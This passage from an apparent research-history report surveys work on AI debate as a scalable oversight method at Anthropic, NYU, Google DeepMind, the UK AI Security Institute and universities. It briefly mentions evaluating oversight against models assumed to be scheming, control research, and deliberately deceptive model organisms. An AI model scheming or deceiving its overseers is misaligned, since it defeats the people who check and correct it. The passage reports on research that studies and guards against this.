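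Bowman and Perez therefore appear to have shifted their main public focus from debate to other work. It is harder to say whether Anthropic has stopped working on debate. Khan, who led the best-known experiment with model debaters, works there and still names scalable oversight as his interest. Short profiles do not list everything a team does, and a company may run experiments for years without publishing them. Anthropic's 2023 agenda was also only a plan to find out whether debate worked, not a commitment to deploy it.

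There is some continuity in the problem. Radhakrishnan's fourth step came from a post by Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt on judging an oversight method under the assumption that the model is already scheming. Research on control starts from the same assumption. The NYU researchers who abandoned the code debates had meanwhile concluded that they needed models built to deceive persuasively, which are in effect model organisms. Someone who wants to test oversight properly therefore has a reason to study deceptive models first. This would explain the change of subject, but neither Bowman nor Perez gives this reason on these pages, and the weak results on tasks without a hidden text could explain it equally well.

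### Debate at other institutions

Much of the prominent debate research of 2025 and 2026 took place elsewhere. Google DeepMind has the most continuous program. Kenton's 2024 comparison of protocols led to the 2026 study in which he, Brown-Cohen and others trained a proposer and a critic together. Brown-Cohen and Irving also worked on the theoretical problem that Bowman had set aside, through the 2025 prover-estimator protocol.

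The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has studied how debate could help show that an AI system is safe. Jacob Pfau, a PhD student at NYU's Center for Data Science and a research scientist on the institute's alignment team, wrote in May 2025 that he was studying which methods and evaluations are needed to complement debate. He pointed to the team's sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

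University researchers have mostly continued to test debate on people and untrained models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and the study by Carro and colleagues examined judges with prior beliefs, a question the live debates at NYU had not covered. Smaller groups, such as Elasky and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment, have worked on protocol design.
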